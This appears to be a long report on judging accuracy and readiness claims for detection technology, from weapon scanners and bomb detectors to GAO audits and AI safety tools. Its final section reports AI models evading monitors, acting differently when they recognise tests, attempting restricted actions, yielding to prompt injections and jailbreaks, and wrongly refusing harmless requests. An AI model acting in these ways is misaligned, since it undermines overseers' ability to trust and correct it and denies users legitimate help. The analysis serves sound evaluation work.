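Evolv, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and software to detect weapons while people keep their bags and coats on. More than 800 US schools have used them. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US law against deceptive advertising, accused Evolv of misleading customers by advertising that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and give fewer false alarms than metal detectors.

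In October 2022 a school's scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The school raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. Ferguson (2024), one of the commissioners, described the same trade-off in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. He wrote that the scanner allegedly failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average settings, and that at higher settings the false alarms removed much of its advantage over a metal detector. Each of Evolv's promises might have been defensible at some setting, but a buyer needed to know whether one setting could deliver them all.

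The FTC's announcement does not define the 50 percent "false alarm rate." If it is the share of harmless people whom the scanner flagged, a school of 1,000 students would have had about 500 bags to check each morning. If it is the share of alarms that were false, half of all alarms were for real weapons, which would be a remarkably good result in a school, where weapons are rare. The first meaning is much more likely, but the term alone does not establish it.

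Evolv also promoted a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, the company had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

No court has tested these allegations, because Evolv settled. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company disagreed with them, admitted no wrongdoing and said the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology. The settlement banned misleading claims about detection, false alarms and test results, and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv separately agreed to pay $15 million to investors who said it had overstated the scanner's effectiveness,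 according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026).

### Detectors of AI-written text

Workado sold subscriptions to software meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised 98 percent accuracy on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. In April 2025 the FTC announced a settlement over this claim. It cited a test in which the software was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said the product did no better than chance.

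Workado sold the software to marketers and other writers and claimed to have trained it on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC's complaint alleged that the underlying model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, and that Workado had neither built nor adjusted it. CyberScoop, a technology news site, reports that the model came from a public repository and covered only text from ChatGPT. Even a high score on abstracts would not have shown how accurate the software was on the other kinds of writing its customers checked.

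The 53 percent figure in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) is a detection rate, the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. The comparison with a coin toss holds only if the model also flagged about half of all human writing. A detector that caught 53 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of human text would be quite useful. The FTC's case did not depend on the coin comparison, since 53 percent was far below what Workado had advertised.

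OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was much more candid about its own detector. When it released the tool in January 2023, it reported that the tool correctly flagged 26 percent of AI-written text in a set of difficult English examples and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written text. A teacher could use both rates to estimate how often an accusation would be false. If AI wrote 10 of every 100 essays, the detector would flag about 3 of those and 8 written by people, so about three in four accusations would be false. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

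Some detectors have since become much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared three commercial products and one free model on texts of different kinds and lengths. The commercial products did better. One of them, Pangram, had near-zero rates of both false accusations and missed AI text, and was the only one to keep false accusations to 0.5 percent or less without missing much AI text. Workado's failure therefore doesn't mean that all such detectors fail. But newer language models have appeared since the study, and writers can use software to disguise AI text. According to CyberScoop, Workado itself offered a paid version that it said could make AI text undetectable.

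### Twenty trials of a bomb detector

Extravagant claims about a detector can be very cheap to test. In the 2000s, British sellers supplied governments with hand-held "bomb detectors" that were little more than a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. Iraq bought the ADE 651 for its checkpoints, and Thailand bought the GT200.

In February 2010 the Thai government tested the GT200. In each trial, testers hid an explosive in one of four boxes, and operators who did not know which box held it tried to find it with the device. They chose the correct box in 4 of 20 trials, while guessing would have been right in 5 on average.

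Twenty trials are enough to identify a useless detector, though too few to prove that a good one works. If the GT200 had found the right box 90 percent of the time, the chance of 4 or fewer successes would have been less than one in a trillion. The result rules out any success rate above about 40 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The test needed boxes, a sample of explosive and someone to keep its location secret. In 2013 British courts sent the sellers of both devices to prison for fraud.

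### Evidence before the claim

In US advertising law, a seller must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC alleged that Workado's figure was false, misleading or "not substantiated at the time the representation was made". The last allegation is the easiest to prove, because the FTC only has to show that the seller lacked adequate evidence when the advertisement ran, even if the claim later proves correct.

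The final order against Workado, which the FTC approved in August 2025, requires the company to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, and to keep that evidence. Workado must also post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

No rule comparable to the FTC's advertising rule covers budget justifications. When the Domestic Nuclear Detection Office justified its new radiation monitors with a success rate they had not reached, it faced only an audit. A company that made the same claim in an advertisement could have faced an FTC case. The closest equivalent was the certification that Congress required for those monitors, which applied only to that program.

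The FTC usually enforces the advertising rule after customers have paid, and it can pursue only a few sellers. The rule also leaves room for argument about what counts as adequate evidence. SoundThinking, for example, can cite several years of commissioned audits, but whether these support the claim of "97% Accuracy" depends on what a city official takes those words to mean.

### Four questions for an accuracy figure

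A buyer can put these questions to a seller before signing a contract:

- **What is it a share of?** The seller should give the numerator and denominator as counts, and state how it treats cases that nobody could settle.
- **Which cases did the testers use?** They should resemble the buyer's own, such as marketing copy for a marketing firm or school bags for a school, and the testers should know the right answer for each.
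- **Who ran the test?** A seller may pay for a test, but it should not choose the cases or edit the report. The buyer can ask for the contract between the two.
- **What was the false alarm rate at the same setting?** Both rates should come from one test of one version. The buyer can then combine them with an estimate of how rare the threat is and work out how many alarms its staff will have to answer.

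## Why reports lean optimistic and how far to discount them

A buyer can ask for counts and test conditions when someone has already tested a product, but many maturity claims are forecasts with no results to check, so the reader has to decide how far to trust the promised date or performance. In the cases so far, including the CAARS cargo scanner and the ASP radiation monitors, most errors made the technology look better than it was. But these programs attracted auditors and critics, so readers can't judge from them how common such errors are. Measuring that requires comparing many reports against one standard.

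### 53 ratings and the auditors' own

The chief information officer of each US agency rates the risk of the agency's major information technology (IT) investments on a five-grade scale, and the White House budget office posts the ratings on a public website. GAO's *IT Dashboard*, published in October 2026, compares 53 of these ratings with GAO's own assessments. The ratings matched for 27 investments. GAO rated the risk higher than the agency did for 24 and lower for 2.

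ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Better IT Dashboard Investment Risk Ratings* explains that GAO searched the fiscal 2025 budget data of 26 agencies for major IT projects with at least $35 million in development work. GAO did not pick the 53 investments because they were in trouble. According to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Finds Federal IT Risk Ratings Understated* (2026), GAO then scored each investment using the agency's own risk register, its list of what could go wrong. In those 24 cases, therefore, the agency's internal records indicated more risk than its published rating did.

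Some of the gaps between GAO's ratings and the agencies' own were wide. GAO rated five investments "high" risk when their agencies had rated them medium or lower, including Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service. GAO checked six investments at the Department of Veterans Affairs and rated all of them riskier than the department had, including four that the department had given the safest rating.

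If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, GAO would see more risk in at least 24 of 26 only about once in 190,000 comparisons. The real odds are less extreme, partly because an agency tends to rate all its projects by the same method, so the six at Veterans Affairs are not independent cases. An auditor also cannot rate a project below the lowest risk grade, so if agency ratings cluster near that grade, most disagreements will be upward. Even so, a 24-to-2 split is unlikely to be due to chance.

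The Departments of Commerce and Defense disagreed with GAO's recommendations, and the Department of Homeland Security said its process already produced accurate ratings, though it agreed to update them more promptly. Five agencies accepted every recommendation, and the Treasury took no position, according to FedScoop's *CIOs often underestimated investment risks on IT dashboard, GAO says*. Veterans Affairs, Homeland Security and the Treasury raised the most substantial objection, that they consider more than the risk register. A technology chief may know, for example, that a listed risk is under control. GAO accepted that ratings involve judgement. To find out whose judgement was better, someone would have to follow the 53 projects and see which ratings predicted the delays and overruns.

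Part of the gap came from old information. Agencies had missed their own deadlines for updating 21 of the 53 ratings. All nine ratings at the Department of Health and Human Services were late, and officials said layoffs in April 2025 had hit the responsible team during an update. Old ratings tend to be optimistic if projects usually get riskier as they go on.

GAO had made the same comparison ten years earlier. *IT Dashboard* (2016) reports that GAO's assessments of 95 investments matched the agencies' ratings 22 times, showed more risk 60 times and showed less risk 13 times. The agencies had rated 61 of the investments low-risk, but GAO considered only 15 to be low-risk, according to Nextgov's *Agency CIOs Undercount ‘High-Risk’ IT Projects, GAO Says* (2016).

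The share of understated risks fell from 63 to 45 percent. Agencies may have improved, but GAO chose the two samples differently. The 2016 sample included only investments that devoted at least 80 percent of their budget to development.

A better procedure also does not guarantee a more accurate rating. In 2016 GAO found that seven agencies, including Veterans Affairs, did not focus on a project's active risks, such as funding cuts, and that some agencies only checked whether staff had followed the rules for managing risk. In 2021 Veterans Affairs sent GAO a new formula that included active risks, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. The department's six understated ratings came later, in April 2025.

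### Possible causes

The simplest explanation is sincere optimism. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a "planning fallacy", in which people imagine the steps of their own project going well and ignore how long similar projects took. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues, students who had no funding to win by giving an early date still expected on average to finish their theses in about 34 days, and took about 55.

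Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, puts more weight on "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a study of 258 transport projects. Planners had underestimated the cost of almost nine in ten, actual costs were on average 28 percent higher than estimated, and the errors had not shrunk in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest forecasters would have erred in both directions and learned from their mistakes.

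One-sided errors can also come from honest forecasters, because funders tend to choose the projects that look cheapest. Suppose two rival projects will each cost $100 million, and each team's honest estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The funder picks the lower estimate, which is $80 million in three cases out of four. The winning estimate therefore averages $90 million, and the actual cost exceeds that average by 11 percent. Economists call this the winner's curse. It does not explain why forecasters failed to correct for it over 70 years.

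Reports may also lean optimistic because of the conditions in which people write them. An attack can create pressure to deploy something quickly. Managers may need to commit their budget before they lose it. Developers may test their own work under conditions that suit it. And many editors may each remove a qualification that seemed minor. The table lists evidence that readers could use to tell these causes apart.

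| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | People with nothing to gain make the same errors | The writers had a worse private estimate |
| Deliberate misstatement | An internal estimate from before the request is worse than the published one | The same errors appear in documents that no funder will see |
| Urgency after an attack | Programs started soon after an attack miss their targets by more | Programs started in quiet years miss by as much |
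| Pressure to spend | Managers sign large contracts before a funding deadline and ahead of test results | Programs with secure funding are just as optimistic |
| Developers testing their own work | Outside testers get worse results from the same device | Outside testers get the same results |
| Many hands | Qualifications in the test report disappear from later drafts | The first draft is as optimistic as the last |

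A program's reports can lean optimistic for more than one reason. Optimism among the staff who kept the risk registers probably doesn't explain the IT ratings, because they had recorded the risks. The gap arose between the register and the published rating. A technology chief might have made a sincere judgement, used an old register or wanted to avoid attention, such as the review the law requires when an investment stays at high risk for four consecutive quarters. Emails or draft ratings could show which of these happened.

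Urgency doesn't fully explain the optimism either. The Department of Homeland Security rushed BioWatch into cities after the anthrax letters of 2001, but more than a decade later it was still missing its forecasts for a replacement. The evidence on self-testing is stronger for the ASPs. They did well in tests after their makers had rehearsed with the test materials, but they then developed serious faults at working ports.

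GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), written for a House subcommittee, gives the most detailed account of the pressure to spend. The Defense Department has to secure funding years ahead, before it fully understands a program's technology, design, cost and schedule. This gives managers an incentive to commit the money quickly through large development contracts so that it is not "lost" to another program. GAO writes that the department too often measures success by money spent. As a result, programs pass their early reviews with overly optimistic assumptions while appearing to be "on track".

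When programs compete for money, a manager who reports that a technology is not ready gives a rival program an argument for taking the funds. A fast start can also be expensive. The Army's program for an augmented-reality headset for soldiers produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which fell short of soldiers' needs, and the Army plans to put them in storage. GAO based its account on years of audits but did not measure how much of the optimism comes from competition for money. The Army's managers may also have sincerely believed in the headset.

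Staff turnover could make the problem worse. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) criticises the department for rotating key personnel too often. A manager who expects to leave in two years has less reason to worry about a promised date five years away, which a successor will have to meet.

Readers can sometimes spot an optimistic date without knowing the motive behind it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) names eight weapons programs that delayed tests, reviews or production decisions without delaying the expected date of a usable system by a similar amount. Their managers may have planned to catch up, but if a test moves back a year and the final date stays the same, readers can ask which remaining steps were shortened.

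### The cost of starting with immature technology

Weapons programs provide some of the best figures on how far estimates miss. GAO's annual reviews have compared programs' first full cost estimates with their latest ones, separating programs that began development with mature technology from those that did not. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) applies two standards for mature technology. GAO's standard requires a demonstration in an operational environment (level 7 on the readiness scale), while the Defense Department's requires only a relevant environment (level 6).

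| Review and standard | Programs with mature technology at the start | Growth in development cost, mature | Growth in development cost, immature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, GAO's standard | 10 percent | 4.8 percent | 34.9 percent |
| 2006, Defense Department's standard | 23 percent | 18.8 percent | 34.6 percent |
| 2007, GAO's standard | 16 percent | 2.6 percent | 32.3 percent |

The second row suggests that a single level makes a large difference. Its "mature" group includes the programs that met GAO's stricter standard and had little cost growth, so the rest of the group, which had reached only level 6, must have averaged more than 18.8 percent.

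These averages come from few programs. Ten percent of the 52 programs in the 2006 review is about five. GAO also weighted its cost averages by program size, so one expensive project could change them a lot. For the cost per weapon, which includes production, GAO published unweighted figures too. Without weighting, the gap between the two groups falls from about 26 percentage points to 17.

Programs with mature technology may also be easier in other ways, such as upgrading an existing system rather than building a new one. The figures therefore cannot prove that maturing the technology first would have prevented the overruns, but they show that the original estimates did not allow for the difference. A program can start with unproven technology and still keep to its budget if the budget includes the cost of proving it.

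In 2007 GAO gave decision-makers three choices: accept the overruns, demand more knowledge before approving a program, or raise the estimate to account for the unknowns. Under the third choice, a $100 million estimate for a program with immature technology would rise to about $132 million to $135 million, based on the averages above.

The Defense Department still starts many programs before their technology is mature. It has a fast track for programs that are supposed to produce a prototype or begin fielding a system within five years. GAO reported in July 2026 that 18 of 40 programs joined the fast track with immature technology between 2018 and 2025, some of it at level 3 or 4. Of the eight programs GAO lists as remaining on the fast track, seven still have immature technology.

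Some programs also do not identify which technologies need to mature, and without that list nobody can carry out a readiness assessment. Eleven programs have joined the fast track since 2018 without naming their critical technologies. The Army did not name the critical technologies for its XM30 combat vehicle until seven years after the vehicle joined, and then found that several were immature.

The consequences can last long after a program leaves the fast track. The Air Force's project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber has moved to the ordinary process and is now expected to take 14 years in total to provide an initial capability. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter joined the fast track with its critical technologies at level 7 or above and reached full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX had an advantage, though, because it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in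 1972.

Immature technology gets into the fast track partly because the department's policy sets no minimum readiness level. The track is for capabilities mature enough to prototype or field within five years, so a manager who sincerely expects rapid progress can meet the rule by forecasting that the technology will be ready in time. GAO recommended that the department require mature technology at the start or develop the immature parts separately, and the department agreed.

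### A program that promises to be ready in two years

Reference-class forecasting turns such records into a prediction. The forecaster starts with how similar projects turned out and only then considers what is special about the new one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea, and Flyvbjerg developed it for public projects. The same steps work for an AI developer's promise to have a safeguard ready by a certain date.

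Suppose an agency says its new air sensor for biological agents will be ready in two years. A forecaster first has to define "ready", for example as having passed an operational test. Otherwise the agency could meet its date by installing an untested device.

The next step is to choose comparable programs. The closest are CAARS, the ASPs and the two planned replacements for BioWatch, none of which reached the routine use officials had planned. Four failures are too few to show the sensor is hopeless. They rule out only a success rate above 53 percent, with 95 percent confidence, by the same calculation that set limits for the radiation monitors' tests. The four programs are also well known partly because they failed.

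A larger class gives a steadier starting point, although its members are less similar. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a review of the 2008 portfolio of major weapons programs, found that 21 percent appeared to be stable and on track with their original cost and schedule goals. The forecaster could start with a 21 percent chance that the sensor will be ready on time. This may be too low, since the figure excludes any program that was on schedule but over budget. It may also be too high, because the programs on track were much newer than the others and had had less time to slip.

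The record also indicates how late the sensor might be. For 26 weapons programs in its 2006 review, GAO found that the average development time had grown from 112.1 months in the first full estimate to 131.3 months in the latest, an increase of 17 percent. There are two ways to apply this to the sensor:

- If delays build up evenly, the last two years will take 17 percent longer than promised, or about 4 extra months.
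- If most delays appear near the end, nearly the whole average slip of 19 months could still lie ahead.

The forecast is then between two years and four months and three years and seven months. The later date deserves serious consideration because problems often appear late. Among 29 programs that had finished development, total costs grew by 28.3 percent, and about 70 percent of that growth came after the main design review, roughly halfway through development. A program that is on budget at that review may still exceed its budget later.

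Both dates may still be too early. Many of the 26 programs were unfinished, so their latest estimates could slip again, and a cancelled program never gets a completion date. Delays also vary widely around the average. Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, an article on GAO's 2026 assessment, mentions a missile-warning satellite that was four months late and a Navy refuelling drone that slipped by two and a half years. The forecaster should give a range of dates and estimate the chance of cancellation separately.

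Finally, the forecaster adjusts for evidence about this particular sensor. The adjustment is simplest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

starting odds = 0.21 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.27

Suppose that independent testers have already shown a prototype working in a city. The useful question is how much more often programs that finish on time have such a result at this stage than programs that finish late. If 80 percent of punctual programs have one and 30 percent of late programs do, the result multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7:

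new odds = 0.27 × 2.7 ≈ 0.71, which is a 41 percent chance

If the sensor has worked only in a laboratory, the forecaster multiplies the odds by 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29, because in this example 20 percent of on-time programs and 70 percent of late ones lack a field result. The chance of being ready on time falls to about 7 percent. The 80 and 30 percent are invented for illustration. A forecaster would estimate them from past programs or try several values to see how much the answer changes.

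A manager's confidence should hardly change the forecast, since the managers of late programs were usually confident too. An independent test, or a series of earlier milestones met on time, distinguishes on-time programs from late ones much better. If every program in the comparison began with immature technology, their record already includes the effect of immaturity, and a further deduction would count it twice and make the forecast too pessimistic.

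### When a discount goes too far

GAO's samples do not represent all technology projects. GAO chose the weapons programs in its 2006 review for their high cost, stage of development and congressional interest. Large programs may well do worse than small ones. The 21 percent of programs on track in 2008 accounted for just under 9 percent of the money, so they were much smaller than average. A reader who applied the record of a $10 billion weapon to a $2 million sensor trial would probably discount the trial's report too heavily.

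Auditors have an incentive to find problems. GAO publicises the savings that follow from its recommendations, and an audit that finds nothing wrong produces none. This does not make its findings false. Agencies can comment on a draft before publication, and in the IT comparison GAO worked from the agencies' own records. It also rated the risk lower than the agencies did in 13 cases in 2016. But rating risk requires judgement, and auditors may lean towards caution as managers lean towards optimism. A fairer test would use reviewers who don't know the agency's rating and have no stake in the result.

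Early technology also often improves. In GAO's 2006 review, the share of programs with all their critical technologies mature was 10 percent at the start of development, 43 percent at the design review, and 67 percent at the decision to begin production. Detectors of AI-written text improved even faster. OpenAI withdrew its tool in 2023, and two years later Pangram's had very low error rates. A low readiness level is therefore good evidence that a device isn't ready now, but much weaker evidence that it never will be.

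Program costs can also rise because the customer orders more units, which doesn't show that forecasts about the technology were wrong. GAO reported that estimated costs for 85 major weapons programs rose by a combined $64 billion, or 4 percent, between 2018 and 2019, and attributed the growth to decisions to buy more of some weapons.

Some published dates already reflect earlier delays. In the 2026 assessment, 43 major weapons programs that had reached an initial capability had taken 132 months on average, while 17 that had not reached it expected to take 149. Adding the 17 percent average slip from the 2006 figures would raise 149 months to about 174, three and a half years longer than the finished programs took. That could be excessive, because the 2006 figures measured slip from programs' first estimates, and many current dates already include some of that slip. But any list of unfinished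 programs will contain a large share of slow ones, and GAO expects further delays.

A reasonable forecast can also turn out wrong. If an official gives each of ten programs a 70 percent chance of finishing on time, we would expect three to be late. One late program is therefore weak evidence about the official's judgement, but seven would strongly suggest optimism. Readers can check this only if officials attach a probability to each date, and the budget documents for CAARS and the ASPs did not include any.

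Finally, a fixed discount would reward exaggeration. If legislators halved every stated chance of success, an honest estimate of 60 percent would count as 30, while a rival's inflated estimate of 90 percent for an identical program would count as 45 and might win the money. Legislators can avoid this by basing the discount on the evidence, so that they discount an estimate less when it comes with independent test results than when it comes with only a date.

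## What AI developers say about their safety tools and what evidence they give

AI developers also have to describe safety technology before anyone knows how reliable it is. They do this mainly in system cards, documents published with new models that describe their tests, risks and safeguards, which are technical measures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. The company that writes the card usually also built the safeguards, designed most of the tests and sells the model, so it combines the roles that the detection office, its contractors and its testers had in the radiation monitor program.

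### What the tools are for

**Safety training** changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that it gives the kinds of answers they rate highly more often. In adversarial training, the developer collects attacks that made the model misbehave and trains the model to respond properly to them. Both methods make the model more likely to behave well, but the improvement may not carry over to situations unlike those in training.

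**Input and output filters** are separate programs that check what a user asks and what the model answers. Many are themselves AI models, called classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a filter with two stages, similar to primary and secondary inspection at ports. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or computer security, and a slower model then examines them and blocks dangerous answers.

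**Monitors** watch AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. A monitor reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If it finds an unauthorised data transfer, for example, it can alert a person or pause the agent. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent and does not approve each action in advance, so some harm can happen before it intervenes.

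**Interpretability** is research into a model's internal workings. A running model produces large sets of numbers called activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to ideas or intentions. A monitor based on activations would not depend on what the model writes about itself. OpenAI already uses a simple version, with classifiers that check activations for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content.

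**Watermarks** are hidden patterns that a developer puts into generated text, images or video so that software can identify the content later. A watermark detector looks for this deliberate mark, unlike the AI-text detectors sold to teachers and publishers, which look for accidental traces. If it finds no watermark, the content may come from a person or from an AI system that doesn't add one.

### Which safeguards work in use

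The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reviews the evidence on these tools. The table summarizes its findings and adds two simpler safeguards, human approval and sandboxing (isolating an agent so that it cannot directly affect the outside world).

| Safeguard | Evidence in its favour | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Effective at teaching beneficial behaviour | Can teach a model to flatter or deceive the people who rate it |
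| Adversarial training | Effective at making models resist misuse | Attackers keep finding new attacks |
| Content filters | Very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse | Need extra computing power; some attacks succeed |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Effective at finding flaws in a model's reasoning | Can be unreliable, because the text may not reflect the real reasoning |
| Monitors of internal computation | Can detect deception efficiently | Not yet robust or reliable |
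| Interpretability and verification tools | Allow more confident assurances of safety | Rely on assumptions and rarely perform competitively in practice |
| Watermarks and metadata | Make AI-generated content easier to identify | People can remove or forge them |
| Sandboxing | Effective at limiting harm | Also limits what the agent can do |
| Human approval | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People trust automation too much and cannot keep up with it |

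"Effective" in this table is a summary of research, not a detection rate. Bengio and colleagues say a key challenge for policymakers is the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. They add that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

Safety training and filters have the strongest record in actual use. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and some of them try to get round the safeguards. Unlike a biological detector, a filter constantly faces real threats, which gives its developer data on how well it works. Bengio and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. This shows that the tools do not stop every attack, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts.

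Developers combine safeguards. If a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and a filter independently catches 90 percent of the rest, 1 percent get through. But if the filter misses every request the model fails to refuse, 10 percent get through. OpenAI trains its model and its biology filters separately to make shared failures less likely.

### Is GPT-6 Astra better aligned?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", according to Transformer, a publication about AI. A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the narrower claim that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", the company's previous leading model. As evidence, it cites a simulation in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

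For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. Each model received the conversation up to the last step and produced a new final step, while another AI model imitated the tool responses. OpenAI's monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at level 3 or above.

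These figures are measurements from a large sample. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand comparisons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in flags is about 30 to 69 percent, so "roughly half" is a fair summary of that reduction.

However, a monitor misses some bad actions, so the number of flags can differ from the number of bad actions. OpenAI reported in the same system card that Astra's chain of thought gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than Sol's does. If the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's serious actions but only 40 percent of Astra's, Sol would have committed about 91 and Astra about 85. Missed actions could explain the whole gap in flags only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol.

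OpenAI's other tests suggest a smaller drop. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, while monitors that saw both the actions and the chain of thought generally did worse. Astra therefore probably committed fewer serious actions in the simulation, but the size of the improvement is less certain than might be expected from the number of tasks.

Astra might also have behaved well because it recognised the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model voiced this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer level 3 flags than Sol. In another check, an AI judge asked to tell real work from simulated work mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6 percent of the time. With a perfect simulation, the rate would be 50 percent.

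Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would indicate a broader harmful plan. With none in 54,218 tasks, the true rate of such flags could still be as high as one in 18,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that handles millions of tasks could produce hundreds of them.

The simulation supports the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol on OpenAI's own programming work, but not that Astra is the world's most aligned model, because no other company's models were included. OpenAI cautions that the results are a better indication of risk inside the company than of safety outside it. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The shorter overview gives the flag comparison without that warning, though it discloses that Astra is harder to monitor.

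*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on Astra's system card, finds the results worrying because a model that misbehaves less often but gets better at hiding what it does is "exactly the scary combination". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra was more likely than Sol to reason about its overseers on several evaluations where graders had scored its behaviour as aligned. OpenAI agrees that such reasoning can make good behaviour less informative. It found more of this reasoning in Astra than in Sol on some tests and less on others.

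Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a similar claim about Claude Opus 5, but gives the rate per completion (a single response from the model) rather than per task. It reported that monitoring caught attempts to get around restrictions or access a service illegitimately in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. If each task took 100 completions, a rate of 0.01 percent could mean such an attempt in about 1 percent of tasks. The figure therefore doesn't show whether Opus 5 behaves better than Astra, which had serious flags in 0.063 percent of tasks. It also excludes any attempts the monitor missed.

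### A claim that holds up

OpenAI's claim that Astra resists prompt injection better than Sol has stronger support. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material an agent will read, such as a web page, to try to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, tried 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one attack succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol.

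This result was measured on a large sample, using attacks from an outside company's contests. In OpenAI's internal test, the share of attacks that failed also rose, from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That looks much better than Gray Swan's result partly because OpenAI counted single attempts. If each attempt had a 0.21 percent chance of success, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time. The rest of the gap probably comes from Gray Swan's attacks being harder. The figure for repeated attempts is more useful to a company that lets an agent read its email, because an attacker can send more than one message.

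The evidence for this claim has limits, but they do not refute it. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests held months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. OpenAI says the tested version of Astra had its safeguards enabled. If Sol was tested without safeguards, some of the improvement came from Astra's safeguards rather than from the model itself. The test also does not measure how often Astra wrongly ignores harmless instructions.

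OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training, is a weaker basis for comparison. Astra refused 98.2 percent of the most severe biology prompts and Sol only 10.3 percent. But OpenAI generated the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so the company did avoid one fault of the radiation monitor tests, in which contractors rehearsed with the test materials.

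### What filters cost harmless users

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it wrote that the model's safeguards were ["robust enough for a general release"]. Anthropic also said that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger on average in less than 5 percent of sessions. That figure includes both correct and false alarms.

If harmful sessions are much rarer than filter triggers, most triggers are false alarms. For example, if the filters trigger in 4 percent of sessions and one session in 1,000 is harmful, 97.5 percent of triggers would be false alarms even if the filters caught every harmful session. Each false alarm is a fairly small inconvenience to the user, because a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

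An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show how much the rate varies among users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent when testers counted refusals as failures. A biologist may trigger the filters far more often than someone using the model to write letters. Anthropic reported that the next version, Fable 5.1, had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company chose a wide safety margin that still blocks some harmless uses.

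OpenAI's evidence on biology requests is more useful because it includes both error rates. The company wrote that Astra was substantially safer than Sol and only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran its own test of the model with its safeguards in place.

| Test | Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
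|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, most severe requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3 percent | 1.1 percent |
| OpenAI, most severe requests | GPT-6 Astra | 99.8 percent | 2.2 percent |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2 percent | 1.0 percent |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | 82.9 percent | 4.7 percent |

Both tests support the claim that the model is safer. The word "slightly" fits OpenAI's own figures, but the false alarm rate rose almost fivefold in SecureBio's test. Readers cannot average the results, because the two organisations used different requests and OpenAI tested the model without its filters. A research laboratory choosing between the models would learn more by testing them with its own questions.

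### Whether test reports support their conclusions

Developers also test whether a model has dangerous abilities, because a model too weak to help build a weapon needs fewer safeguards. Unlike a company selling a bomb detector, which wants its product to score well, a company that wants to call its model harmless benefits from a low score. A poorly run test can lower the score and make the model look safer.

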